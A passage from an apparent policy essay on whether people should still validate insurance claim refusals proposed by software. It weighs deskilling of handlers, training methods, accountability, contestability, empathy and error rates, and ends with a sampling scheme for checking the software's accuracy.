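Junior handlers used to learn on simple claims, which software takes over first. Bellizia and colleagues imagine an underwriter who now reviews 200 straightforward applications a month but in future would review only 10 or 15 difficult ones. She would then need 13 to 20 years to see as many files as she now sees in one year. She would probably learn more from each difficult file, but she might lose her sense of what a normal one looks like.

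They suggest mentoring, rotation between kinds of decision, and simulators like those nuclear plant operators use to practise for emergencies. It is unclear how much insurers have changed adjusters' training. EIOPA expects training suited to each person's role but doesn't prescribe its content or require trainees to practise without AI.

An experiment with logic puzzles suggests how such practice might work. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants who asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. This may be partly because weaker participants asked more often. Skill was more closely linked to how much people still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help. The paper suggests interfaces that encourage a first attempt or give only partial hints.

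A claims department could apply this by having trainees decide the files in the random sample before they see the software's answer. An experienced examiner would have to decide the same files separately, because a trainee's judgement isn't reliable enough for measuring errors. That costs more, and a competitor may hire the trainee once she is good. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models this problem and shows that workers' ability to change employers affects how much practice a profit-maximising firm gives its staff and which workers get it. A firm that considers only its own profit may therefore keep fewer people in practice than its customers would want, so supervisors have a reason to ask firms about this.

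### Should people still validate refusals if software is better?

Bellizia and colleagues expect software to take over most routine work, leaving people with ambiguous and high-stakes cases. The argument for going further and removing people from routine refusals rests on a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI alone was better than the person.

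Others want to keep human validation however accurate automation is, mainly for the sake of accountability, empathy and the ability to contest decisions. The Californian doctors who campaigned for clinicians to review medical refusals made compassion part of their case. The title of Davis (2026), *Why claims leaders want AI to automate tasks, not decisions*, indicates that some in the industry also prefer to leave decisions to people.

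The accountability argument is that somebody should answer for a refusal. Critics can reply that the board already does and, like Green, object that the reviewer ends up taking the blame for faulty software. Evidence can show whether being answerable reduces reviewers' mistakes, as it did in the simulated flight task, but not whether a family is owed a decision by an identifiable person.

Contestability means a customer can challenge a refusal and have someone reconsider it. A right to object after the decision would provide this without human validation, but only for customers who use it. An insurer could test how much this weakness matters by having experts re-examine refusals that customers accepted, and comparing those made by software with those a person had validated. If far more errors went uncorrected among the software's refusals, a right to object would be a poor substitute for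 validation.

Empathy matters most in claims like those that follow a death or a house fire. Surveys and trials can show whether customers understand a refusal better, feel more fairly treated or provide more relevant facts when they talk to a person. But an insurer can have an employee talk to the family while software makes the decision, so these results wouldn't settle whether a person or software should decide. Some people will think a grieving family deserves human attention even if it makes no measurable difference.

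The choice is hardest if human validation reduces accuracy. Suppose software alone would get 0.5% of the 3,000 refusals wrong, and software with a reviewer would get 1% wrong. Keeping the reviewer would then deny 15 more families a year money they were owed. Someone who values human validation for its own sake has to decide whether it is worth those extra errors, and may decide differently for a €90 phone claim than for a €90,000 house fire.

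An insurer that wants to drop validation on these grounds first has to show that its software is that good. To support a claim that the error rate is below 0.5%, experts would need to re-examine about 600 refusals proposed by the software and find no errors, with further samples for small groups and severe losses. The insurer would also need people who can still recognise a wrongful refusal. If the law allowed it to automate the rest, it could send 300 of the 3,000 cases to handlers who decide them from the original file, without seeing the software's proposal. This would keep those handlers in practice and let the insurer compare their decisions with the software's.
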